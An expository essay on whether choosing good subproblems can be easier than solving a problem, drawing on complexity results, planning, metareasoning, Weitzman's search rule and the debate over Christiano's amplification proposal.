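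Many problems consist of variables that each interact with only a few others. A tree decomposition sorts the variables into overlapping groups and connects the groups in a tree. Every pair that interacts must share a group, and the groups that contain any one variable must be connected to each other. The width is the size of the largest group minus one. Suppose 100 yes-or-no variables form a chain in which each interacts only with its neighbours. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to set them all. But the chain divides into 99 overlapping pairs with four settings each, so a solver can work along it and consider only 396 settings. Arnborg, Corneil and Proskurowski (1987), in *Complexity of Finding Embeddings in a k-Tree*, proved that finding the smallest possible width is NP-complete. They also gave an algorithm that, for any width fixed in advance, checks in polynomial time whether a problem has a decomposition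 that narrow. The time grows exponentially with the width, so narrow decompositions, which help a solver most, are also the easiest to find.

The best decomposition can be hard to find even when the task is easy. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai, Abel and colleagues, 2018) studies value iteration, a planning method that updates its estimates of how good each state is in rounds until they settle. Subroutines that carry the planner from one state to a distant one reduce the number of rounds. Value iteration takes time polynomial in the number of states, but finding the fewest subroutines that let it finish within a given number of rounds is NP-hard. The paper also gives fast algorithms that come close to the best set in tasks without chance events, but they take more work than solving the task itself, so they are not worth using to plan a single task.

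Each step of a resolution proof is trivial to check, so nearly all the difficulty of finding one lies in choosing the intermediate clauses, which serve as lemmas. Atserias and Müller (2019) proved in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* that finding a resolution proof is NP-hard even if it can be polynomially longer than the shortest one.

They show how to turn any formula F of a standard type into a second formula, G, which roughly encodes the claim that F has a short refutation. If an assignment satisfies F, you can use it to refute G quickly. You go through the supposed refutation line by line, finding something true in each, until you reach the last line, which is empty and so can't contain anything true. If F is unsatisfiable, every refutation of G is enormously long. For a G of size 10,000, a refutation takes roughly 10,000 lines in the first case and 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number, in the second.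 A method that reliably found reasonably short proofs would therefore also solve satisfiability.

All these results are about worst cases, and the proofs use formulas built to be difficult. Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal (2004) noted in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* that DPLL programs that also learn new clauses as they search could already handle many significant real-world problems in verification, planning and design. These programs do this without knowing the best variable to branch on.

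### Asking the most useful question next

A doctor who cannot work out the best sequence of tests can still ask which test would tell her most now. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, worked out conditions under which this greedy strategy does nearly as well as the best one. Let Δ(q | A) be the expected gain from asking question q when you already have the answers A. The conditions are:

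- **Questions do no harm on average.** Δ(q | A) is never negative.
- **Questions have diminishing returns.** If B contains all the answers in A and perhaps some more, Δ(q | B) is no greater than Δ(q | A).

If both are true, k greedy questions achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the expected value of the best k-question strategy. This is because, with diminishing returns, k further questions can add at most k times as much as the best single question adds now. Each greedy question therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and after k questions at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap is left. For five questions, that is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

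The solver doesn't have to judge questions perfectly either. If each question she picks is at least half as useful as the best available, the guarantee falls to 39 per cent, and asking twice as many questions brings it back to 63. The guarantee is weaker if she has to keep asking until she reaches a fixed total. Under somewhat stronger conditions, the greedy strategy's average number of questions is at most the best possible average times a factor that grows with the square of a logarithm. Golovin and Krause originally claimed a plain logarithm, but in 2017 other researchers found a flaw in the proof.

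This is the best evidence that a solver can choose good subquestions without having the solution. But it assumes she has a fixed list of questions and knows how likely each answer is, whereas in exploratory search the right question may not be on any list. It can also be hard to tell whether returns diminish. Golovin and Krause had to withdraw an earlier claim that returns diminish in one model of how a product spreads through a social network.

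Returns don't diminish when clues are useful only together. Suppose two sealed envelopes each contain a random digit, and the last digit of the sum of the two digits opens a safe. You learn nothing about the code from the first envelope you open, but you can work it out after opening the second. Golovin and Krause describe extreme cases as treasure hunts. They prove that, without diminishing returns, no fast method can guarantee more than a tiny fraction of the best result on every problem, given standard assumptions in complexity theory.

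Lemmas can work like the envelopes. Proving that J(x) implies J(x + 1) doesn't help prove I(65,536) until someone also proves J(0) and derives I from J.

### Subgoals that interfere

Achieving one subgoal can also require undoing another. In 1987 Richard Korf, a computer scientist who analysed planning as search, called subgoals serialisable if there is an order in which a solver can always achieve them one at a time without undoing any already achieved. Subgoals with no such order are non-serialisable.

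In a standard example with three blocks, block C is on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. If you put A on B first, you have to move C to the table to free A, and then take A off B again to put B on C. If you put B on C first, C is still on A, so you have to take B off again to free A. Two workers who each took one subgoal would keep undoing each other's work.

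The solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. If you add "C on the table" as a subgoal and achieve it before the other two, you never have to undo anything. This extra subgoal isn't in the statement of the goal, just as the midpoint that helps to prove two angles equal isn't in the statement of the theorem.

Interference also depends on what one worker passes to the next. *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* calls two subgoals trivially serialisable, for a given type of plan, if a planner can extend any such plan for one of them into a plan for both. A worker who writes "move A onto B at some point" lets the next one insert the missing moves before it, which is impossible if the first worker has already put A on B. In factored cognition, partial plans may therefore be safer to pass on than finished pieces, although someone still has to fit them together.

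Simon gave a reason to expect that many real problems are easier than the worst cases. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Cubicles in the same room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. To predict the temperatures over several days, you need only one average for each room.

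He thought such systems were common because they are easier to build. Suppose a watchmaker assembles watches from 1,000 parts, with a 1 per cent chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. If an unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption, he completes about one attempt in 23,000. If he instead builds stable units of ten parts and then joins those units ten at a time, each unit succeeds about nine times in ten. Evolution and engineers should therefore tend to produce things made of stable parts, and questions about those things should often divide along the same lines.

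Planning programs provide some support for this. Lipovetzky and Geffner's *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* defines a measure of a planning problem's difficulty, also called width, and describes a search whose time grows exponentially with it. In many standard test domains, the width is small when the goal is a single fact. The search could also divide a goal with several parts into a sequence of subgoals, without any estimate of its distance from the goal.

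But people designed those test problems, and Simon's argument applies to things that people or natural processes have already built. It is less reassuring about open problems, which have usually stayed open because the obvious ways of dividing them failed. A proof that nobody has found has not been through the interruptions that favor watches built from stable parts, so it may not divide into such parts.

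### How people choose subgoals

People often choose subgoals sensibly without working out the best ones. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2022), Correa, Ho and colleagues proposed that people choose subgoals that make planning easy without making the route much longer. In their model, a plan's score is the number of steps in it plus the time spent finding it. A good set of subgoals keeps the average score low over all the trips someone might make on a map.

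The best subgoals therefore depend on how the person searches. On a small grid, a subgoal at the midpoint saved work for a search that explored evenly outwards from the start, but it slowed a random walk, because the walk is likely to reach the goal without passing through the midpoint.

Correa and colleagues tested the theory on 806 people, using 30 maps drawn at random from the 11,117 ways to connect eight places into a single network. Participants first made 30 trips between places that were not directly connected, plus some shorter trips. During a trip they could see only the connections from their current location, but between trips they could look at the whole map. They then said which places they would use as subgoals.

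Among the theories that derive subgoals from the purpose of decomposition, one based on the amount of search required predicted the answers best. The simple rule of choosing the place that lies on the largest number of shortest routes between other places predicted them even better. In a house, that place would usually be a doorway or hall. The same rule did well in Jinnai and colleagues' experiments on a grid of four rooms, where the best subroutines started close to the doorways.

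The subgoals people named were more weakly linked to the routes they had taken. When there were several shortest routes, 75 per cent of the time people had taken one that passed through the subgoal they later named, compared with about 71 per cent if they had chosen among those routes at random. The task was also very different from exploratory search because there were only eight places to choose from and participants could see them all.

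### When the cost of choosing pays off

The doorway rule takes a lot of work to apply exactly. To find the place that lies on the most shortest routes, you have to work out the shortest route between every pair of places. That isn't worth doing for a single journey, but it can be for someone who will travel there for years. If finding a useful set of subgoals takes as much work as 100 undivided searches, and each search then takes almost no work, the work saved will match the work of finding the subgoals after about 100 tasks.

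Korf gave a clear example in 1985. People who solve a Rubik's Cube have to disturb pieces they have already placed, so they learn sequences of turns that put those pieces back. Korf's program found a table of such sequences by search, and could then solve the cube from any starting position without searching again.

Jinnai and colleagues prove that finding the best set for many tasks is also NP-hard, but only because a single task is a special case. In practice, a program can still learn to make choices that work well. Lagoudakis and Littman, in *Learning to Select Branching Rules in the DPLL Procedure for Satisfiability*, observed that no known rule for picking variables was best in all cases, and investigated training a program to choose among the rules during the search. Distillation similarly saves computation by training a model to imitate an expert's subquestions. It helps least with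 research problems that resemble nothing in the training data.

The critics are therefore right that the best decomposition can be as hard to find as the solution, or harder. But a solver rarely needs the best one, and their claim is false of decompositions in general, since greedy questions, narrow tree decompositions and reusable subgoals can all take much less work to find than they save. The claim is nearly true when a problem is new and its parts are easy once somebody has named them. Choosing the parts must then take nearly all the work, because C cannot be less than T − P. Christiano and colleagues could still be right that choosing the parts is strictly easier than the task, but the difference would be negligible. If the parts are also useful only together, a solver can't count on finding them by asking the most promising question first.

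## Replacing exploration with questions about what to try next

In describing amplification, OpenAI assumes that a person can identify clear smaller components of a piece of a task. In its example, she divides the defence of a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. The objection is about problems where she can't name any components. The main reply is that she can still ask what to try next. This is a meta-level question, one about how to proceed rather than about the subject matter, and she can delegate it like any other.

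Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on amplification, described how this might work in a game he called relay programming. Each player spends ten minutes on a programming problem and then emails notes to a fresh player. His example was to find the smallest cube for which exactly five rearrangements of its digits are also cubes. He didn't know how to solve it and doubted that he would get far in ten minutes. But he imagined that the first player might think of three plausible approaches and put a stack of tasks at the top of the email:

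1. Investigate approach A and summarise how promising it is.
2. Do the same for approach B.
3. Do the same for approach C.
4. Read the summaries and pursue the approach that looks best. If it fails, write down what happened, return to the summaries and choose again.

If the stack runs out, the next player summarises the lessons so far and looks for a new approach, so nobody has to know at the start which approach will work.

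Suppose approach A tests every rearrangement of each cube's digits, and approach B sorts each cube's digits and looks for cubes that then match. For example, 345³ = 41,063,625 and 384³ = 56,623,104 both become 01234566. Twelve different symbols have 479 million rearrangements, but there are fewer than 10,000 cubes with up to twelve digits, so a player could report within ten minutes that B looks like it needs much less computation.

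Somebody still has to think of putting the digits in order. "What approaches are there?" is a meta-level question too, but a worker who passes it on gives the next worker no more information than she had. Eventually one of them has to answer from what she already knows. The stack ensures that the workers try the approaches on the list, but the list may not include the right one.

### Searching a little, then searching deeper

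A commenter raised a sharper version of this difficulty in response to *Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018), in which Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. The commenter asked about solutions that suddenly come to mind after hours or years of thought, and guessed that the brain spends that time building and testing conceptual frameworks, which it uses to guide a search. People can't inspect those frameworks or the rules of thumb that guide the search, so it is unclear how they could use them to break a task down. Workers could try every possibility instead, but that would take exponential time.

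Christiano answered by comparing amplification with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. If such a system can learn to behave creatively, he argued, so can amplification, because the amplified system can carry out the same search. The commenter still thought this would be exponentially slow. Christiano pointed to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It never searches the whole tree of possible games, but repeats three steps:

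1. Search a small part of the tree.
2. Train a neural network to imitate the results of that search quickly, though imperfectly.
3. Search again, using the network to judge the positions where the search stops.

Suppose a network is trained to reproduce the judgements of a search that looks four moves ahead. Another four-move search that uses the network to evaluate its end points looks roughly as far ahead as an eight-move search, apart from the network's mistakes. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are 810,000 sequences of four moves but about 656 billion of eight. The searches correspond to amplification, and training the network corresponds to distillation. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as closely related to Expert Iteration, an earlier technique that alternates between search and training.

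This reply is conditional, because Christiano says in the prize post that he is looking for safe counterparts to particular techniques, including AlphaZero's, and he was content for amplification to fail at tasks those techniques can't learn either. (He thought keeping the search from producing harmful results was harder.) So the comparison doesn't show that either method can do research. Another commenter on *Prize for probable problems* pointed out that AlphaZero depends on a fixed calculation that determines who has won, without error or uncertainty. A researcher who is still formulating her problem has no such calculation.

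### A shortcut that nobody can state

William Saunders, another AI safety researcher, spelled out how the process could work for finding a string of 0s and 1s that passes some test. There are only 1,024 strings of ten bits, so an amplified system can try them all. A new model trains on the results and learns which parts of the search tree it can skip. The next amplified system uses that model to search longer strings with less computation than trying them all would take.

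The first commenter replied with a counterexample. Suppose that whether a string s passes the test depends on another string, t. While training on ten-bit problems, the model learns that the first bit of s nearly always equals the parity of t (1 if t contains an odd number of 1s, 0 otherwise). Given an eleven-bit problem, the model asks one copy of itself for a solution starting with 0 and another for one starting with 1. This shortcut predicts only the first bit, which each copy already has, so each still faces 1,024 ways to fill in the rest. Knowing the shortcut would let the original model choose which half to try, but it can't inspect what it has learned.

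Saunders suggested that before workers follow a branch, they always ask a meta-level question about how likely a search from that partial solution is to find a complete one. The model learns from earlier searches how to answer this question. When t contains an odd number of 1s, it would rate the branch that starts with 1 as more likely to lead to a solution, even though nobody has stated the rule. The worker would search that half first and rarely need the other. Saunders compared this to the network that estimates the value of positions in a game program. He noted that it improves the average case but not the worst case.

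The commenter objected that this seems to require somebody to have foreseen the form of the shortcut, when the model might instead have learned a procedure, G, that turns t into a list of complete guesses. In principle, Saunders's question can cover this too. If G produces four equally good guesses and three of them start with 0, the model should give the 0 branch 75 per cent. Together, such answers at every level determine the probability of every complete string. But to give them, the model has to do something equivalent to running G whenever it considers a branch, and practice on short strings may not teach it to do that on long ones.

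Saunders replied that workers don't need every shortcut to carry over, only enough to make each round's search somewhat deeper. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned to predict expert moves without necessarily learning every rule of thumb the experts used, and its predictions still guided its search well. But Saunders was not sure this fully solved the problem. He thought that within some range of ability, a system trained directly might solve problems that one trained by amplification could not.

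### Twenty bits

A small calculation shows how much depends on the answers. Suppose exactly one 20-bit string passes the test, out of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. A worker builds a string one bit at a time and asks at each step which branch is more likely to contain the solution. If the answer is right 90 per cent of the time, one descent from the first bit to the last succeeds with probability

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

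She therefore needs about eight independent descents on average, or roughly 160 choices. If the answers are right half the time, about one descent in a million succeeds, which is no better than guessing whole strings.

| Answers that are right | Average descents, 20 bits | Average descents, 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 million | 10³⁰ |
| 70% | 1,253 | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 80% | 87 | 5 billion |
| 90% | 8 | 38,000 |
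| 99% | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Even quite accurate advice leaves the search exponential. If the advice is right 90 per cent of the time, each extra bit multiplies the number of descents by 1.11, compared with 2 for guessing. To keep the number of descents steady as strings get longer, the error rate has to fall in inverse proportion to the length. For example, an average of one error per descent keeps the number of descents below three for long strings.

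The calculation also assumes that each new descent has a new chance of getting the right answer. If the same question always receives the same wrong answer, all eight descents will take the same wrong turn. The worker can then deliberately go against the advice. If she does so at most twice in each descent, she can reach 211 different strings. There is a 68 per cent chance that one of them is the solution, provided errors at different levels are independent.

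Perfect advice would be as hard to get as the solution itself. In satisfiability, the question "is there a solution that starts with 0?" is another satisfiability problem. Anyone who could always answer such questions could build a solution with one question per variable. Yampolskiy's *Computing Partial Solutions to Difficult AI Problems* mentions a related result that, for NP-complete problems, finding a fraction of the bits in a satisfying assignment is as hard as finding all of them. Like the other hardness results, this one is about worst cases.

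Delegating the choice of what to try next therefore shifts the difficulty to answering accurately. That can still be a large gain, because a worker who is right 90 per cent of the time saves nearly all the work without knowing the solution. Premise 4 is too strong if it implies that further questions can never supply the missing structure. But a worker who has no idea which branch is better doesn't find out by phrasing her uncertainty as a question.

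### Where the accuracy could come from

One possible source is a record of earlier attempts. *Amplification Discussion Notes* (Saunders, 2018) records Christiano's suggestion that workers could try out many concepts and keep those that distinguish good lines of inquiry from bad ones. Mathematicians' sense that a proof is elegant might be such a concept. Suppose the record contains 100 lines of inquiry, of which 20 succeeded, and a proposed definition of elegance fits 16 of the successes and 8 of the failures. Then two thirds of the lines that fit the definition succeeded, compared with a fifth overall. A worker could check this without knowing how the definition was found.

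Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought asked what would happen if the workers lacked even the concepts of "proof" and "inquiry" and had to learn them in the same way. He worried about whether people could still tell if they were happy with reasoning so far removed from their own concepts. He also saw that discussion made little progress on this because any example people can discuss uses concepts they already understand well.

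Records can help workers add approaches to the list as well as rank them. Christiano proposed asking for an analogy with a known example, or for a procedure that would produce more designs like several successful ones. These questions give a worker more guidance than "What approaches are there?", but they work best when the new solution has something in common with the old ones.

A worker can also finish a partial solution quickly in several ways and count the successes. Suppose trial completions succeed 10 per cent of the time from a good branch and 1 per cent of the time from a bad one. Twenty completions will then include at least one success 88 per cent of the time from the good branch and 18 per cent from the bad one, which helps to tell them apart. In the 20-bit puzzle, however, a random completion has only a 1 in 524,288 chance of success even if the first bit is right, so twenty completions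 from either branch would almost certainly all fail. Trial completions work only if the worker can already solve the rest of the problem some of the time.

The worker's own sense of progress is less promising, since the people in Metcalfe and Wiebe's experiment could barely predict which insight puzzles they would solve. The whole group's success rate on each puzzle predicted this much better. So a model that has learned from many people's attempts might judge a branch better than the person working on it, if enough people have attempted something similar.

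### Language models as guides

Developers of language models now use a training loop much like the one Christiano described. A model makes many attempts at problems in mathematics or programming whose answers a computer can check, and training makes steps like those in the successful attempts more likely. The model may then solve in one attempt what used to take it a hundred. But if every attempt fails, the model has nothing to learn from. It gets its first rules of thumb from human writing, which contains many worked examples in mathematics and programming. How far the loop can take the model beyond those rules is uncertain.

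Searching a tree of possible answers is harder than searching a tree of chess moves. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has about 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers that are 1,000 tokens long. Some programs therefore search over whole steps of reasoning and use trial completions to decide how long each step should be. They compare the scores of answers continued from the present point with those continued from the proposed step, and spend more computation on difficult steps.

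DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that it had tried a tree search inspired by AlphaZero. The search could improve a model's answers when a trained network guided it, but the company struggled to improve the model itself through repeated rounds of search and training. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that the round-to-round improvement Christiano relied on doesn't automatically carry over from board games to ordinary language.

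This approach has worked better in formal mathematics. AlphaProof follows AlphaZero's general design, but uses the proof checker Lean instead of a game's rules to determine success. For the hardest problems, it generates many variants and trains on them before returning to the original. It can therefore build up a record of attempts at similar problems even when none existed beforehand. Imperfect guidance can also help. AlphaGeometry 2's best guesses were rarely enough on their own, but they worked well as part of a large and varied search.

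Evidence from open-ended research is less encouraging. The agent that Kirgis and colleagues asked to build a detector worked through something like Shlegeris's stack, but it didn't look for more approaches after trying the six it had. Its tests may also have led it to reject a good approach too early. Expert reviewers aren't a reliable guide either. Si and colleagues found that reviewers' scores for proposed ideas were only weakly related to the scores of the finished projects.

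Research may need far fewer right answers in a row than the 20-bit puzzle does. Suppose a project involves five major choices, each among four approaches, and only one sequence leads to a result. A researcher choosing at random would find it once in 1,024 attempts. With advice that is right 60 per cent of the time at each choice, the researcher would find it in about 13 attempts on average, if the errors are independent. At a week each, 13 attempts would take three months, which many researchers could spare. The search would take much longer if it took more than a week to tell that an attempt had failed.

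## Deciding how much search each approach deserves

A researcher who has several approaches and a rough idea of each one's odds of success still has to decide which to try first and when to give up on it. Deciding takes time that she could spend on the approaches. Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations are worth the time and other resources they use, where a computation can be anything from one step of a program to a week's work on an idea.

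### The value of a computation

Suppose she has to choose between approach S, which she knows is worth 50, and approach T, which is worth 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. T is worth 40 on average, so without more information she would pick S. If she first runs a pilot test that shows whether T works, she gets 100 four times in ten and falls back on S the rest of the time, for an average of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70. The test therefore raises her average by 20, minus whatever she spends on it.

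In general, the value of a computation c is the expected gain in the value of the action she chooses, minus the cost of computing:

VOC(c) = E[max_a E[U(a) | result of c]] − max_a E[U(a)] − cost(c)

U(a) is the value of action a, and E is an average over everything she considers possible. So a computation is worthless if it can't change her choice. For example, if the pilot test could only move T's chance of success to 0.35 or 0.45, she would pick S either way.

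*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they should improve a decision. Good wanted to use it to control a chess program's search. From the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a theory and applied it to a program that played Othello. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that Russell and Wefald's full definition also counts the benefit of any further computations that the result makes worthwhile, so the formula above is a one-step version. A perfect metareasoner keeps computing as long as some computation has positive value, and then acts.

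Hay and colleagues show that she may put more effort into a particular decision than it is worth, although on average she will not. In their example, one option succeeds half the time. The other is equally likely to have a success rate of one third or two thirds, and she can simulate it with a little effort. Whenever she has seen equal numbers of simulated successes and failures, she knows exactly as much as she did at the start. If simulating was worth starting, it is then worth continuing, however many simulations she has already run. She will almost certainly stop eventually, but no fixed limit on the number of simulations is right for every case. A long search without an answer is therefore not always a sign of bad judgement.

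### Weitzman's rule

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out the best order for trying approaches in one important case. The searcher knows what each approach costs and the odds of each payoff, but she has to pay the cost to learn the actual payoff. She can stop at any time and keep the best payoff she has found. Each approach gets an index z, which solves

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

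where X is the payoff and c is the cost. The index is the payoff she would need to have in hand already to be indifferent about trying the approach. She should try approaches in descending order of index and stop once her best payoff is higher than every remaining index.

| | Approach A | Approach B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 | 18 |
| Payoff if it works | 100 | 60 |
| Chance that it works | 20% | 90% |
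| Average net result alone | 10 | 36 |
| Index | 50 | 40 |
| Average net result if tried first | 38.8 | 37 |

A's index comes from 0.2 × (100 − z) = 10, and B's from 0.9 × (60 − z) = 18. If she starts with A, she pays 10, stops if she gets 100, and otherwise turns to B:

−10 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 36 = 38.8

If she starts with B and it works, she has 60, which is more than A's index, so she stops. She turns to A only if B fails:

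−18 + 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 37

She should start with A, even though B is much better if she can try only one approach. Trying A takes few resources and leaves B available, but a success with B would end the search before she learned whether A would yield 100. Weitzman concludes that approaches with a low chance of success but high rewards are prime candidates to try early. The index also ignores how bad the bad outcomes are, so A's index would remain 50 even if a failed attempt still yielded 30.

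When every success is worth the same, as when any proof of a theorem will do, the simpler rule is to start with the approach that has the highest chance of success per unit of effort. An idea with a 10 per cent chance that takes two days to test (5 per cent a day) should come before one with a 40 per cent chance that takes ten days (4 per cent a day).

### What the rule assumes

*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) notes that under this rule the searcher can fix the order in advance, and the results determine only when she stops. Research rarely works like that, because a failed attempt usually changes what she thinks of the other approaches. Suppose a third approach, C, has the same cost, odds and payoff as A and depends on the same doubtful assumption. Under the rule, she would try C as soon as A failed, although A's failure may have shown that C will fail too. *Weitzman's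 Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) studies a version of the rule for such cases, in which the searcher updates the odds and recalculates the indices after every trial. To use it, she has to know how the approaches are related.

She also has to know the odds. A small error in her estimate of A's chance of success can make her try the approaches in the wrong order, because A's index falls below B's once that chance is less than one in six. The mistake makes little difference if the true chance is close to that point. At 16 per cent, starting with A yields 36.2 on average and starting with B yields 36.6. At 5 per cent, starting with A yields only 29.2, while B alone would yield 36.

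The most problematic assumption for exploratory search is that she has a complete list of approaches. Weitzman says his model leaves out projects that one can abandon halfway and new opportunities that turn up along the way. She could add "spend a week looking for more approaches" to the list, but she would have little basis for giving it an index.

Even with a complete list and known odds, a simple index may not exist. Weitzman's searcher has to try an approach before she can use it, but people can often choose one without investigating it first. In an example from Hay and colleagues, option P is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option Q is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and finding out the value of each costs 0.2. If a third option is worth 0, investigating P first is better, with an average of 1.05 after costs against 1.01 for Q. If the third option is worth 1, investigating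 Q first is better, with an average of 1.20 against 1.14 for P. No pair of scores for P and Q that ignores the third option could give the right order in both cases.

### Deciding how to decide

Working out the best plan takes computation too. If the researcher chooses actions imperfectly because finding the best one takes too much computation, she presumably also chooses imperfectly among methods for choosing actions, among methods for choosing those methods, and so on.

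In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) describes a choice between $100 and a bet that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. You have all the information you need, but you may not know what it implies. You could guess, test the number on a computer, or buy a book of algorithms to find a quicker test, and you may not know whether the book is worth its price.

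Lipman starts with the set of possible actions. D₁ adds every procedure for choosing among them, D₂ adds every procedure for choosing among the members of D₁, and so on. He looks for a set that already includes every procedure for choosing among its own members, so that the process stops there. The infinite sequence D₁, D₂, D₃, … generally doesn't lead to one, because a procedure that uses a computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on forever, doesn't belong to any set in the sequence. But set theorists have numbers for counting beyond an infinite sequence. Lipman proves that continuing the construction far enough along these numbers always leads to a set where it stops, provided that no single computation can reveal too much.

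This result shows that an economist can consistently assume that people choose whatever looks best to them, even when their options include thinking further. It doesn't show how to choose well. Lipman stresses that the economist, not the person choosing, carries out the construction, and that the person's view of her options may be completely wrong. Mongin discusses the same regress in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* while challenging the idea that optimising is enough to make someone rational.

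For a researcher or a tree of workers, the main problem with the regress is the time it takes. If each level of deciding takes a tenth as long as the level below it, a 15-minute task and all the deciding above it take 15 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …) minutes, which is less than 17. The regress does harm when deciding takes about as long as the task. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, but that some metareasoning can still be better than none or than trying to do it perfectly.

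### Estimates and learned rules

The usual shortcut, valuing each computation as if it were the last, tends to make the searcher stop too early. Suppose a known method succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and she can simulate a new one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. After s successes in n simulations, she should estimate its chance of success as (s + 1)/(n + 2). That is 1/2 at the start and 2/3 after one success, still below 70 per cent. A single simulation can't change her choice, so if she follows the shortcut she won't run any. But two successes in a row, which happen a third of the time, would raise the estimate to 3/4. Trying for them is worthwhile if each simulation costs less than about 1 per cent of what a success is worth. The difficulty is the same as with the two sealed envelopes, where neither digit is useful without the other.

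Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the shortcut recommends another computation, the best policy does too, so the shortcut can only err by stopping too early. Better approximations look further ahead but simplify something else. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes one that breaks the problem into smaller ones, each comparing a single option with its best alternative.

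Some popular methods for guiding search in games use rules developed for gambling machines, where every trial costs money and a player should avoid machines that pay badly. But simulating a bad-looking move in Go takes no more computation than simulating a good-looking one. Hay and colleagues argue that these rules therefore lead to too little search of options that currently look poor, and report that their own rules did better in Go and in simple one-off choices.

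A searcher can also learn from practice which computations tend to be worthwhile. *Learning to select computations* treats metareasoning as a game in which the positions are states of belief, the moves are computations, and each move carries a penalty. A program can practise this game and learn a quick rule for choosing moves. As with reusable subgoals, the learning is worth the effort only over many similar tasks.

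### Schedules that need no odds

Suppose a randomised program solves a problem in one hour with probability 0.1 and otherwise takes 1,000 hours. Letting it run to the end takes about 900 hours on average, while restarting it with new random choices after each unsuccessful hour takes ten. A searcher can choose that cut-off only if she knows how the running times vary, but she can still divide her time sensibly without knowing the odds.

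In 1993 Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman found a schedule that requires no such knowledge. It runs the program for these numbers of time units, restarting after each:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Every second run of a given length is followed by a run twice as long. In the first 15 runs, the program spends eight units of time on each length: eight runs of one unit, four of two, two of four and one of eight. Whatever the best cut-off is, the schedule spends a fair share of its time on runs close to that length. Apart from a constant factor, its average running time is at most about L × log L, where L is the best average possible with full knowledge of the odds. When L is 1,000, the logarithm (in base 2) is about 10. No schedule chosen without knowing the odds can avoid the logarithm altogether, but *On Universal Restart Strategies* reports that using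 a small sample of problems to adjust the run lengths and how fast they grow can sometimes improve performance considerably.

Restarting after a time limit is convenient for short-lived workers, because anyone can enforce the limit without understanding the problem. It works only if a new attempt has a real chance of going differently, and each restart discards anything learned in the last attempt.

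Leonid Levin had described an even more general method in 1973. Levin search takes turns running every possible program, giving each l-bit program about 2⁻ˡ of the time, and tests everything the programs produce. If an l-bit program finds a solution in time t, including the test, Levin search finds one in about 2ˡ × t. The factor 2ˡ doesn't depend on the problem's size, so in theory the method is as fast as the best program for the job, up to a constant factor. For a 20-bit program, that constant is about a million. For a 100-bit program, about as much information as a dozen characters of text, it is about 10³⁰.

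Levin search is a full answer to Meno's paradox because it needs only a test for a solution, but it is of little practical use because its running time includes a constant factor that grows exponentially with the length of the program it must find. Prior knowledge can shrink this constant. If commands learned from earlier work, like DreamCoder's, shorten the program from 100 bits to 30, the constant falls from about 10³⁰ to about a billion.

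### Choosing subproblems by memory

People can't hold many possibilities in mind, which gives them a different reason to prefer one subproblem to another. Cheyette, Chen and colleagues studied this with the game Minesweeper in *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose* (2025). In Minesweeper, numbers on a grid show how many neighbouring squares hide mines.

In their first experiment, 103 people (after exclusions) solved 12 small boards one square at a time. The experimenters set the order of the squares, using one order that kept the demands on memory low and one that did not. Players learned the correct answer after each square, but for some of them it did not stay visible on the board. In the unhelpful order, people were less accurate at first but improved as the game went on. Those who couldn't see earlier answers got worse during the game compared with those who could. So both a good order and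 a visible record of earlier answers helped people reason with limited memory.

In the second experiment, 55 people chose their own order, but could see only a three-by-three window that they moved around the board. Cheyette and colleagues compared their play with a model that builds up a subproblem one clue at a time. Before adding a clue, the model estimates

expected information gained − β₁ × expected information forgotten − β₂ × time

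Dropping the subproblem and starting another is assigned a value of 0. This measure is the value of a computation with an added penalty for forgetting. The memory limit that best fit people's behavior was 13.8 bits. Five hidden squares have 32 possible arrangements of mines. Recording which three are still possible takes 12.3 bits and recording which four takes 15.1, so the limit is enough for three arrangements but not four.

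The model predicted fairly well when people would first get each square right (a correlation of 0.75) but was less accurate about how long they would look at it (0.54). Its predictions got much worse when Cheyette and colleagues removed the memory limit, or kept the limit but made the model ignore it when choosing subproblems.

People who don't know the solution can still choose useful subproblems by considering how much they can keep in mind. This is easier in Minesweeper than in research because the board shows all the clues and each clue suggests a subproblem.

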